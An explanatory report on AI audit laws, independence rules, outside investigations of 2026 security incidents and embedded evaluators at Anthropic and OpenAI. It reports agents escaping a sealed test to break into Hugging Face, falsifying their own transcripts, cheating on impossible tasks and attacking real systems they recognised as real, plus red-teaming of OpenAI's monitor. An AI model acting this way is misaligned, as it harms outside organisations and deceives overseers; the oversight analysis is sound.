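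The access rights are stronger. Auditors can see all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. But the developer can require them to read documents on its premises, forbid copying and restrict note-taking. These restrictions protect trade secrets, but they could make it harder for an auditor to defend a disputed finding later.

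The report goes first to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The Act gives officials who ask to see the report access only to a redacted version, whereas SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General the full report.

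A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, and Wilson Sonsini notes that the Act expressly bars private citizens from doing so. A bad audit report can lead to a lawsuit, but the Act does not require the developer to delay or withdraw a model because of it.

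Illinois has one rule that can formally keep a model out of the state. From 1 January 2027, a large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it, which could help officials spot an auditor's undisclosed ties to the company. But the rule doesn't address safety, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

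### California's rules for auditors

In California, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Both laws regulate the people who check AI systems, but neither requires developers to hire them.

SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organisations", auditors whose expertise in assessing AI risks the state has recognised. According to the chaptered text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) page, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organisation, for example over a conflict of interest or a misleading report. Under section 8898.4, developers do not have to hire one of these organisations to release a model.

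The independence criteria in California's SB 813 closely resemble the definition in the EU's Code of Practice, but don't expressly rule out financial dependence on the developer. The bill tells the agency to consider whether an organisation has "no operational or management dependence". Separate provisions allow an organisation to take fees at market rates if the fees don't depend on the result, and require it to ensure that financial relationships don't affect its judgement. A firm that earned 80 per cent of its income from one developer would struggle to meet the Code's definition, but might satisfy California's if it had good internal safeguards. The agency could close this gap when it writes the detailed criteria.

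Each recognised organisation must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes in its funding that affect its independence. It doesn't have to report its findings about particular models. Developers have an incentive to hire such an organisation because, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider that an audit under the state's standards took place, though the audit doesn't settle the case.

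AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors and is stricter about their staff. According to the text on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) page, from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without joining a public state register. A covered AI audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A test only of what a model can do, such as whether it can help someone make a virus, probably falls outside that definition.

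A registered auditor can't have any interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It can't audit a system or control that it materially helped to design or operate. It can't assign anyone to the audit who worked for the company in the previous 12 months and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. No one working on the audit can seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. These rules would have covered several of the ties that Bak-Coleman found missing from AEF-1's specific questions.

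An earlier version barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit. The legislature cut this to a ban during the audit, so an auditor could apply for a job there as soon as the audit ended. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence standards instead of these rules. The state can remove other auditors from the register for misconduct, after giving them a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision, and can refer cases to the Attorney General.

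### The state and city laws compared

| Law | Who it covers, and from when | Audit, model test or disclosure | Independence rule | Who receives the report | Does a bad report block release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers that use covered hiring tools; enforced since July 2023 | Yearly bias audit of the tool | No work on the tool; no job with, or financial interest in, the employer or vendor during the audit | The employer, which publishes a summary | No, but the employer can't use a tool without an audit |
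| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs; audits from 2026 | Yearly compliance audit | Auditors' best practices, then state rules | The developer and Attorney General; a redacted copy for the public | Not automatically, but the bill banned release at unreasonable risk |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue, for the main duties; since January 2026 | Disclosure | None | No audit report | No |
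| New York State, RAISE Act | Same thresholds; from January 2027 | Disclosure | None | No audit report | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds; filing from 2027, audits from 2028 | Disclosure and a yearly compliance audit | No financial interest either way; no fee that depends on the result | The developer; redacted copies for the state and public | No |
| California, SB 813 | Organisations that want state recognition; criteria due by 2028 | Voluntary assessment | No operational or management dependence; no fee that depends on the result | No set recipient for findings about a model | No |
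| California, AB 1405 | Auditors who check compliance with state law; from 2029 | Registration of auditors; no duty to have an audit | No impairing interest; no auditing one's own work; a 12-month gap for some former employees | The audited company | No |

SB 1047 came closest to tying a model's release to an outside auditor's report, because it combined an audit with a ban that a court could enforce. Under SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, a developer can release a model whatever an outside auditor finds.

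### Congress and the White House

A federal law could replace these separate state systems. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a federal centre would license verification organisations and set their conflict-of-interest rules. Large developers would have to hire a licensed organisation twice a year to check their compliance and assess whether their safety frameworks were adequate. The centre would receive the results and could refer cases to the US Attorney General.

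The draft would therefore have allowed an auditor to criticise the developer's framework, whereas under the Illinois rules auditors mainly check whether the developer followed it. The draft would also have sent the findings to a regulator without letting the developer control what officials see.

In July the same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act, short for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting. Licensed verification organisations are a key part of that bill too, according to CNBC (2026). Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the idea, helped draft the bill, and OpenAI has told one of the sponsors that it supports the provision. But the bill hasn't become law. On 10 September MLex (2026) described federal legislation as stalled, and in October CNBC still called the government's role unclear.

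President Trump preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, he and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it also provides for a board committee.

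The word "or" lets a company keep its promise by hiring either an auditor, who might spend a week checking whether the safety team followed its procedures, or an evaluator, who might spend a month trying to make a model misbehave. The published wording doesn't define "independent," and "partner with" leaves open who pays and who can publish. According to Reuters, the accord doesn't specify how the reviews should work.

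The board committee could matter more than it seems, but only if it receives evaluators' full reports before a launch. Trump called the accord "morally binding", so a company that ignored it would face embarrassment but no legal penalty under its terms.

### A developer with $600 million in revenue

Suppose Marlow, an invented developer, earned $600 million in 2025 and each year since. It is about to release a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations to customers throughout the United States. It hasn't signed the White House accord.

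If the release is in December 2026, the main American law that applies is California's SB 53. Marlow must already have published a safety framework, and it must publish a transparency report no later than the release. If it didn't use outside evaluators, it can say so in the report and proceed with the release. It can't make false or misleading statements about its risks, but California doesn't require an independent check of the report.

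The other frontier laws add little at that point. The RAISE Act's main duties and Illinois's filing duty both start on 1 January, although WXXI News reports that developers must register with New York from November 2026. SB 813 has produced no recognised organisations for Marlow to hire, and AB 1405's register is more than two years away. The FRONTIER Act is only a bill. Local Law 144 does not apply to the release, though Marlow would need a bias audit if it used a covered tool to recruit its own staff in New York City. If Marlow also sold the model in Europe and had signed the EU Code, it might well need outside evaluators before the release there.

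If Marlow had earned $400 million in 2025 and reached $600 million only in 2026, SB 53 wouldn't treat it as a large developer until January 2027. If it released in December 2026, it wouldn't have to publish a risk assessment or any statement about outside evaluators, but it would still have to publish a shorter transparency report.

By 2028 Marlow must publish its framework and transparency reports under all three state laws. It can probably use one set of documents, because DLA Piper (2026) finds the laws very similar in scope and substance apart from the Illinois audit. It must also keep a current disclosure statement on file in Illinois. If it had failed to do so throughout 2027, the daily penalties would have totalled $365,000, about 0.06 per cent of a year's revenue.

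Marlow now needs its first Illinois audit, but not necessarily before the release. It might hire an auditor in February 2028, release the model in April and receive the report in September. If the auditor finds that Marlow skipped the biological test it promised in its framework, customers will already have been using the model for five months. Marlow has 30 days to publish the redacted report, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, about 0.17 per cent of Marlow's revenue. The Act still doesn't require Marlow to run the test before selling the model to anyone else.

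Marlow could also hire a state-recognised verification organisation, if California has recognised any by then, perhaps to reassure customers or to prepare for lawsuits. AB 1405's rules on auditors start only in 2029, so a person who left Marlow in January 2028 could help to audit it that February, as long as the Illinois report disclosed the tie.

### Arguments about compulsory audits

One objection to compulsory audits is cost. METR's investigation of a security incident at OpenAI used about $400,000 of free model credits, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article that Senator Jerry McNerney's office republished. That figure excludes staff time, but the investigation was unusually large. A compliance audit that mostly involves reading documents and interviewing staff should use far less computing power. Even a $1 million audit would cost Marlow only as much as the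 maximum first fine, which is a small fraction of its revenue. The revenue threshold exempts smaller companies, which would find an audit harder to afford.

A stronger objection is that there are too few auditors. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" in a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. They argued that auditors need recognised credentials, clear standards and real consequences for misconduct. These groups represent companies that would have to undergo audits, but the shortage is real. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, and CNBC reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

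The shortage is a stronger argument against compulsory model tests than against audits like Illinois's. Few people can judge whether a model is hiding its abilities, whereas large accounting firms already know how to check a company's controls and could hire technical experts to help. Illinois also needs few audits, since few companies pass both thresholds. The requirement starts in 2028, about 18 months after the law was signed, which gives auditors time to prepare. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026, so the supply of evaluators can increase when customers are willing to pay, though their judgement and independence may not improve as fast as their headcount grows.

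The trade group TechNet worries that states will adopt conflicting standards, and points to separate proposals in Ohio and Connecticut. So far the three states with frontier laws have mostly copied one another. Illinois will also accept compliance with a federal law instead of its own if the federal law requires equivalent audits and incident reports. Conflicts could still become serious if a dozen states each defined an independent auditor differently. That risk is a good reason for Congress to act, but a weaker reason for states to wait.

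Box-ticking is harder to prevent, because a company that must have an audit may want the cheapest acceptable report. Illinois lets developers choose and pay their auditors, an arrangement that helped make Gujarat's pollution audits unreliable. Freedman argues that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". Oversight would help if officials rechecked some audits, as the researchers did in Gujarat, but Illinois doesn't provide for this.

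A developer's framework can also be so vague that it is easy to follow. If it promises "appropriate external testing", almost any outside test will satisfy the auditor. A developer that makes a more precise promise runs a greater risk of breaking it and paying a penalty. Illinois could therefore encourage weaker frameworks unless public criticism discourages them. Letting auditors also judge whether the framework is adequate, as the federal discussion draft would, would reduce this incentive.

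The main argument for requiring audits by law is that a company can break or withdraw a voluntary promise just when keeping it becomes burdensome. The nonprofit SecureBio agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before release, and narrowed its work to fit. It then received four business days, according to the disclosure that NPR describes. AEF-1 advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio could publish the shortfall, but there was no regulator it could ask for more time.

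Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies have "all the bargaining power" and that the law should require them to use outside evaluators and define the extent of the evaluators' work. NPR added that no such laws existed. That is correct for pre-release testing in the United States, but Illinois had already enacted an audit requirement.

Some developers now ask for more than the states require. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in June 2026 that third-party testing by qualified organizations should be compulsory for the most heavily trained models, and that the government should be able to block or reverse an unsafe release. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported SB 315. A common rule appeals to a company that already pays for outside testing, because its competitors would have to pay for it too. Large companies can also cope with new rules more easily than small ones,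 so their support isn't strong evidence that a rule is well designed.

Under Illinois's law, a developer writes its own framework and can weaken it, but must publish any material change and its justification within 30 days. The auditor can then hold the developer to the new text, and outsiders can compare it with the old one. This is better than a voluntary pledge that a company can quietly drop. The law would be a much stronger safeguard if someone other than the developer chose the auditor, and if the developer had to resolve serious findings before its next release.

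## Outside investigations after the security incidents of 2026

An annual audit does little to inform the public about a security failure that happened last week. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking abilities in an environment it had tried to seal off from the internet. The agents found a way to communicate with one another, and about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible, as Lawfare recounts.

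OpenAI then invited outsiders to study what its agents had done. Within weeks, several developers disclosed other break-ins that had happened while an outside company, Irregular, was testing their models, so someone also had to investigate Irregular.

### What OpenAI asked the investigators to find out

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their working conditions in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, joined them as a METR contractor. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

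On 29 July the outside investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to examine. Six concerned the facts of the attack: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and how they worked together. The seventh, added at OpenAI's request, was whether the test's design had contributed to the attack.

According to the investigators, perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the test's targets were impossible to attack in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. This explanation is plausible, but it is also less damaging to OpenAI than a fault in how it trains its models would be. The investigators had agreed not to examine that training, the company's safeguards, the extent of the breach, or OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

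OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, from 26 June to 13 July. By OpenAI's own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they broke into more of the company's systems after 13 July. The investigators could therefore describe the attack in detail but could not judge whether OpenAI should have anticipated it.

METR had proposed a more ambitious investigation in late July. According to The Decoder, it wanted investigators to establish the basic facts, test whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and then look for the root cause, for example by checking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner.

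The OpenAI inquiry was the narrower kind. It produced a detailed public account about six weeks after the attack, which is quick for an event of that size. But OpenAI was still the only source for the root cause, the finding that matters most to anyone deciding whether to release the next model.

### Two days that became six

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. It invited the investigators back twice, after they pointed out in their drafts what they couldn't establish.

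| Visit | Transcripts available | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | The investigators didn't know how complete the material was |
| 5 and 6 August | The same set of about 285 | Most of the activity in the attack was missing from it |
| 15 and 16 August | About 1,300 | Small gaps remained |

A transcript records what one agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. OpenAI had picked the early transcripts by searching for signs of a break-in, so the investigators were relying on a selection made by the company they were investigating. They checked this selection against a separate record of messages between agents. In a random sample of 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the senders of only three of those in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts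 covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

Nothing suggests that OpenAI was hiding the missing transcripts. It confirmed the gap and then supplied a much fuller set. But an investigator with only the transcripts would have struggled to notice that most were missing. Anyone investigating a developer needs at least two sources of evidence to check against each other.

The extra days also changed the findings, because the investigators learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts. They found clear signs of this in about 7 per cent of them, all apparently small experiments. If OpenAI had ended the inquiry after two days, as planned, the public might never have heard about it. The investigators had no right to a second visit and could only ask for more data and disclose what was missing.

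The investigators' access remained limited to the end. They estimated that they had records of just over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main message board. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, and they couldn't question the unreleased model that made up about 95 per cent of the attackers, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers.

### A suspect model as research assistant

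Many of the transcripts were millions of words long, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it.

The AI agents helping with the investigation made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept the attackers' view of events. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials and a misleading description to submit malicious code, and the summary written by the investigators' AI didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

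GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, making up about 5 per cent of the agents. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but they couldn't rule it out. A model from another developer would have avoided this problem, though OpenAI might not have wanted a competitor's system to read its transcripts. The investigators could also have used a second model to repeat the most important parts of the analysis. As AI systems produce more records than people can read, an investigation's independence will depend partly on which AI reads them.

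### Redactions, edits and the next invitation

OpenAI let the investigators describe the scope and terms of their work but could redact any other non-public information. Developers and evaluators argued about this right again that autumn. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures and details of how it had trained and used the unreleased model.

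The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. Readers have to trust them, but the investigators had seen the full text and put their names to the statement.

They also revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. These changes are harder to assess than redactions, because readers can see where a number has been blacked out but wouldn't know if a warning had moved from the first page to the fortieth. Without the earlier drafts, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's comments made the report fairer or only less critical.

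The investigators admit in a footnote that they knew their work might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. They stand by their substantive claims. Concern about future access therefore affected the decisions of three respected researchers, even though OpenAI wasn't paying them.

How much it affected the investigators is unknown, and the experiments on auditors' bias suggest that people are poor judges of their own bias. The published report certainly includes unflattering findings, including that agents often recognised that the attack was out of bounds and that, in the transcripts, none tried to alert a human. But nobody carried out a second inquiry on stricter terms to compare it with. OpenAI's own report came out on the same day and drew partly on the investigators' work,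 so agreement between the two isn't fully independent confirmation.

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates under its own legal authority, and the airline can't exclude it from future investigations. The board relies on manufacturers for technical help, so they can still influence it, but it doesn't have to please them to keep its access. An AI investigator with similar powers could have set its own dates and questions at OpenAI. It would also need staff as skilled as the people METR and Redwood sent.

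### When the tester is part of the incident

Irregular has offices in Israel and the United States and tests how well AI models can hack. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Securing the AI Frontier*, Irregular's co-founder Dan Lahav talks about doing security work with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Ynet's *Meet the gatekeepers of AI* reports that Irregular raised $80 million. Sequoia was one of the investors and has also invested in OpenAI. This gives Sequoia a reason to want both Irregular and its client OpenAI to look good, but it doesn't show that anyone influenced Irregular's findings.

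Anthropic went public first, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes how Claude models broke into three real organisations' systems during tests in Irregular's environment. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the fourth incident, which Anthropic found while preparing records for METR, also happened in a test that Irregular had built. In all four incidents, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet.

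Other clients of Irregular had the same problem. On 29 July, the company told OpenAI that OpenAI models had exploited a real website during its tests. According to CTV News, Meta said it was investigating a similar break-in by one of its models and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on one test, in which a malicious employee tries to steal data from a fictional firm. Irregular's engineers had checked the firm's invented name but missed a real website that used it. When some models couldn't reach their simulated target, they attacked the real site. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which made them hard to spot. It disabled the test, reviewed its logs and began its own audit. It also argues that some tests need internet access to be realistic, since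 real attackers have it.

Parts of this account are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's. Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different one, though the companies may be counting differently. Irregular also doubts that the incident reveals anything notable about any model's behaviour. But Anthropic found that in all four of its runs of that test, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real and kept attacking it, which would matter to someone deciding whether to release a model.

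When The Record, a cybersecurity news site, asked what Irregular's spokesperson meant by "no current open issues", the spokesperson wouldn't clarify whether this referred to misconfigurations or to undisclosed incidents. Irregular also said it had no evidence of any breach of its customers' systems. A professor told The Record that this was probably true but could mislead, because the victims were other organisations.

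### Who should examine a failed test

At first, only the people involved in these tests examined them. Anthropic reviewed its own transcripts and worked with Irregular, which ran a parallel investigation. OpenAI's public account of the damage relied on Irregular's findings.

Each company had an interest in how it explained the incidents. Irregular says it usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete its tests, so haste may have contributed to the mistakes. But a firm that wants repeat business has little reason to complain about its clients' deadlines. Anthropic had a reason to describe the incidents as operational failures rather than flaws in Claude, and in July it mostly did, although it also accepted part of the blame.

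Anthropic brought in an outside investigator, METR, and offered it all the transcripts and the chance to run the models concerned, which OpenAI hadn't allowed with its main model. By September METR had signed an agreement to investigate all four incidents. It does not appear to have published its findings on the break-ins. Its November report on Anthropic's research was a separate project, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic's offer covered its own material, but METR would also need access to Irregular's records and staff to explain why Irregular's machines were online and why nobody noticed for months.

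Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, which had different interests, both examined a failed test at the institute. The institute had deliberately given models internet access but hadn't told them clearly how they could use it. Its monitoring detected suspicious activity on 28 July, three days after the test began, and the institute contained it within about an hour. It told OpenAI on 3 August and published a report the next day. In October it published another report alongside Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which examines why Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's limits in nine of 43 runs.

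Anthropic calls the institute's October report independent. It was independent of Anthropic, but the institute had designed the test that went wrong. Reports from both the developer and the tester are still better than one alone here, because each has a reason to look for faults in the other's work, though neither has much reason to dwell on a mistake they share.

Because developers used the same few testers, Irregular's mistake affected several of them. Sharing testers also helped to spread the warning. Anthropic alerted Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. The break-ins don't prove that Irregular was more careless than its competitors, since it may run more of the riskiest tests, and other testers may not have searched their records as thoroughly. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.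 This is only partly reassuring, because METR was checking its own work.

Developers and testers could make a fair inquiry more likely by naming an investigator in their contract before testing begins, when neither knows who might be at fault. The contract could also require both to preserve their logs and hand them over after an incident. Irregular itself has called for rules on sharing transcripts to be set in advance.

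## Evaluators placed inside the companies, September to December 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring embedded evaluators into his company, in an essay urging AI developers to slow down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that OpenAI would match the pledge. Embedded evaluators stay at the company, whereas the outsiders who studied the Hugging Face attack had to leave OpenAI after each visit and wait for another invitation.

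Both companies promised evaluators freedom as well as access. According to Reuters, Amodei wanted them to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that Anthropic meant to let evaluators observe training, speak with staff and examine how it builds and deploys models. NPR quotes Altman as using the phrase "employee-like access".

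This access could make up for a weakness of ordinary testing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to know whether test results mean much outside the settings evaluators tried. An evaluator inside the company can also look at what a model did during training or while employees used it for real work.

The pledges left much unspecified, including who would pay the evaluators and whom they would report to. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

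### What the evaluators asked for

On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluators. The signatories set five conditions:

1. Evaluators must be independent and keep full editorial control. A developer can't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or reward them for particular findings.
2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them share where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
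3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. The company should let them speak promptly and without a filter to its board. It can redact reports only within a time limit, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. The company can't retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. They need protection from lawsuits, and funding that will survive a critical report.
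5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

Anthropic's executives now approve a risk report before its directors see it. An evaluator who could contact the board directly could raise a concern with the directors while the executives were still deciding. The reported terms of the arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI have since made do not include a right to such contact.

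The exception for intellectual property is broad. Much of what makes a model dangerous or safe, such as how the developer trained it, is also commercially valuable, so a company could comply with the wording and still remove most of the evidence from a report.

The signatories included staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, all of which soon had evaluators placed at Anthropic or OpenAI. They signed in a personal capacity, but their employers stood to gain from better terms. That interest doesn't make the conditions wrong, and some of them would cause an evaluator to lose business.

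Apollo Research wanted outsiders to study how a developer trains its models, because tests of the finished model would not be enough to catch scheming. In what it calls a training-run assessment, evaluators examine saved versions of the model, the tasks it was trained on, the behaviour that was rewarded and the developer's response to warning signs. A model that has learned to deceive might behave well in a final test even though its training records show that deception was rewarded. Apollo also promises in its own norms to keep anyone with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation.

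METR published its terms on 14 October. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to let evaluators be open about redactions and limits on access. According to thezvi, METR proposed an alignment assessment that would broadly survey misalignment, meaning behaviour that developers did not intend, and also wanted to analyse incidents inside the company.

OpenAI issued its own principles in September. According to Reuters, it named subjects for outside evaluation and wanted companies and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing. Assessors would disclose their methods and conflicts of interest and control their findings, while the company could protect sensitive information.

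A scope agreed in advance gives both sides certainty and stops an evaluator from looking through confidential files without a reason. But it can make unexpected findings harder to pursue, which is the main difference between an evaluator and an employee. An employee who notices something odd can usually ask about it the same afternoon, while an evaluator with a fixed scope may have to negotiate first. At OpenAI in August, the investigators learned that some agents had falsified their own transcripts, but only because the company let the investigators return.

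### The talks over editorial control

The companies' negotiators appear to have offered evaluators less freedom than their chief executives did. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One source said the companies had also discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

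The fear of leaks is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, a credential for using public models, and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. But editorial control does little to prevent leaks, because someone who has memorised a training method can take it to a rival even if the company cuts it from their report. A ban on working for two developers at once would address the problem more directly, but it would be expensive for a small organisation like METR, which works with both companies.

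By 8 October the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had progressed, according to one of Reuters' sources. Anthropic told Reuters that "significant control" did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them.

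OpenAI answered that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Neither company flatly denied the story. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and OpenAI's answer did not rule out approval of parts of a report. OpenAI had also recently departed from the practice it described. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to OpenAI to attack the system it uses to monitor its AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the nonprofits agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the nonprofits couldn't independently disclose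 the redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future.

OpenAI accompanied both researchers on site and kept their devices on its premises. The researchers still found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the nonprofits hadn't verified the fixes. A company can evidently learn a lot from evaluators working under restrictive terms, which may be one reason it feels little pressure to offer better terms.

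### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe that OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with third-party evaluators. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

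OpenAI disputed their account. It said that it was committed to embedding external assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee who shows an evaluator a document without permission has communicated with an evaluator and may also have broken a rule about sensitive information. To judge whether the dismissals were fair, an outsider would need to know what the three shared, whether their jobs allowed it, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches, none of which is public.

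Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to him or to third parties. He has an obvious grievance, but their fear is plausible even if OpenAI had good reasons, since the remaining staff can see who lost their jobs but not the evidence. Embedded evaluators rely on employees to mention things that nobody thought to ask about. The Forum's fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation, but not the employees who talk to them.

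### METR, SecureBio and Faculty at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access to its systems. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers that the company is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. In the middle tier they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. The top tier adds access close to an employee's, and METR is the only organisation in it so far.

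SecureBio is in the lowest tier, though Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the current review. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, before deciding what Faculty could see or how it would report.

| | METR | SecureBio | Faculty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Model evaluations, adversarial testing, and whether models behave as intended |
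| Staff and duration | Six people; no end date reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Limited | Not settled when announced |
| Who pays | METR, from donations | Not reported | Anthropic |
| Who picks interviewees | Not reported; Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Not reported | Not reported |
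| Redaction | Narrow categories, which METR can publicly question | Not reported | Not settled when announced |
| Publication | No approval needed | Anthropic must approve | Anthropic reserves approval for firms new to it |
| Commercial ties | Free use of Anthropic's models | None reported | Accenture and Anthropic run a joint business group |

METR's terms come close to the Forum's fifth condition. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The terms exclude model architecture, which is a real gap because a model's design can affect how well anyone can monitor its reasoning. But the exclusion is defined, so METR can tell readers when it matters.

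Six people may still be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs predicted that the team would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents while also designing its own tests, and warned that "something goes unreviewed." METR can use AI to read faster, as the Hugging Face investigators did, but its staff would then have to check the AI's work.

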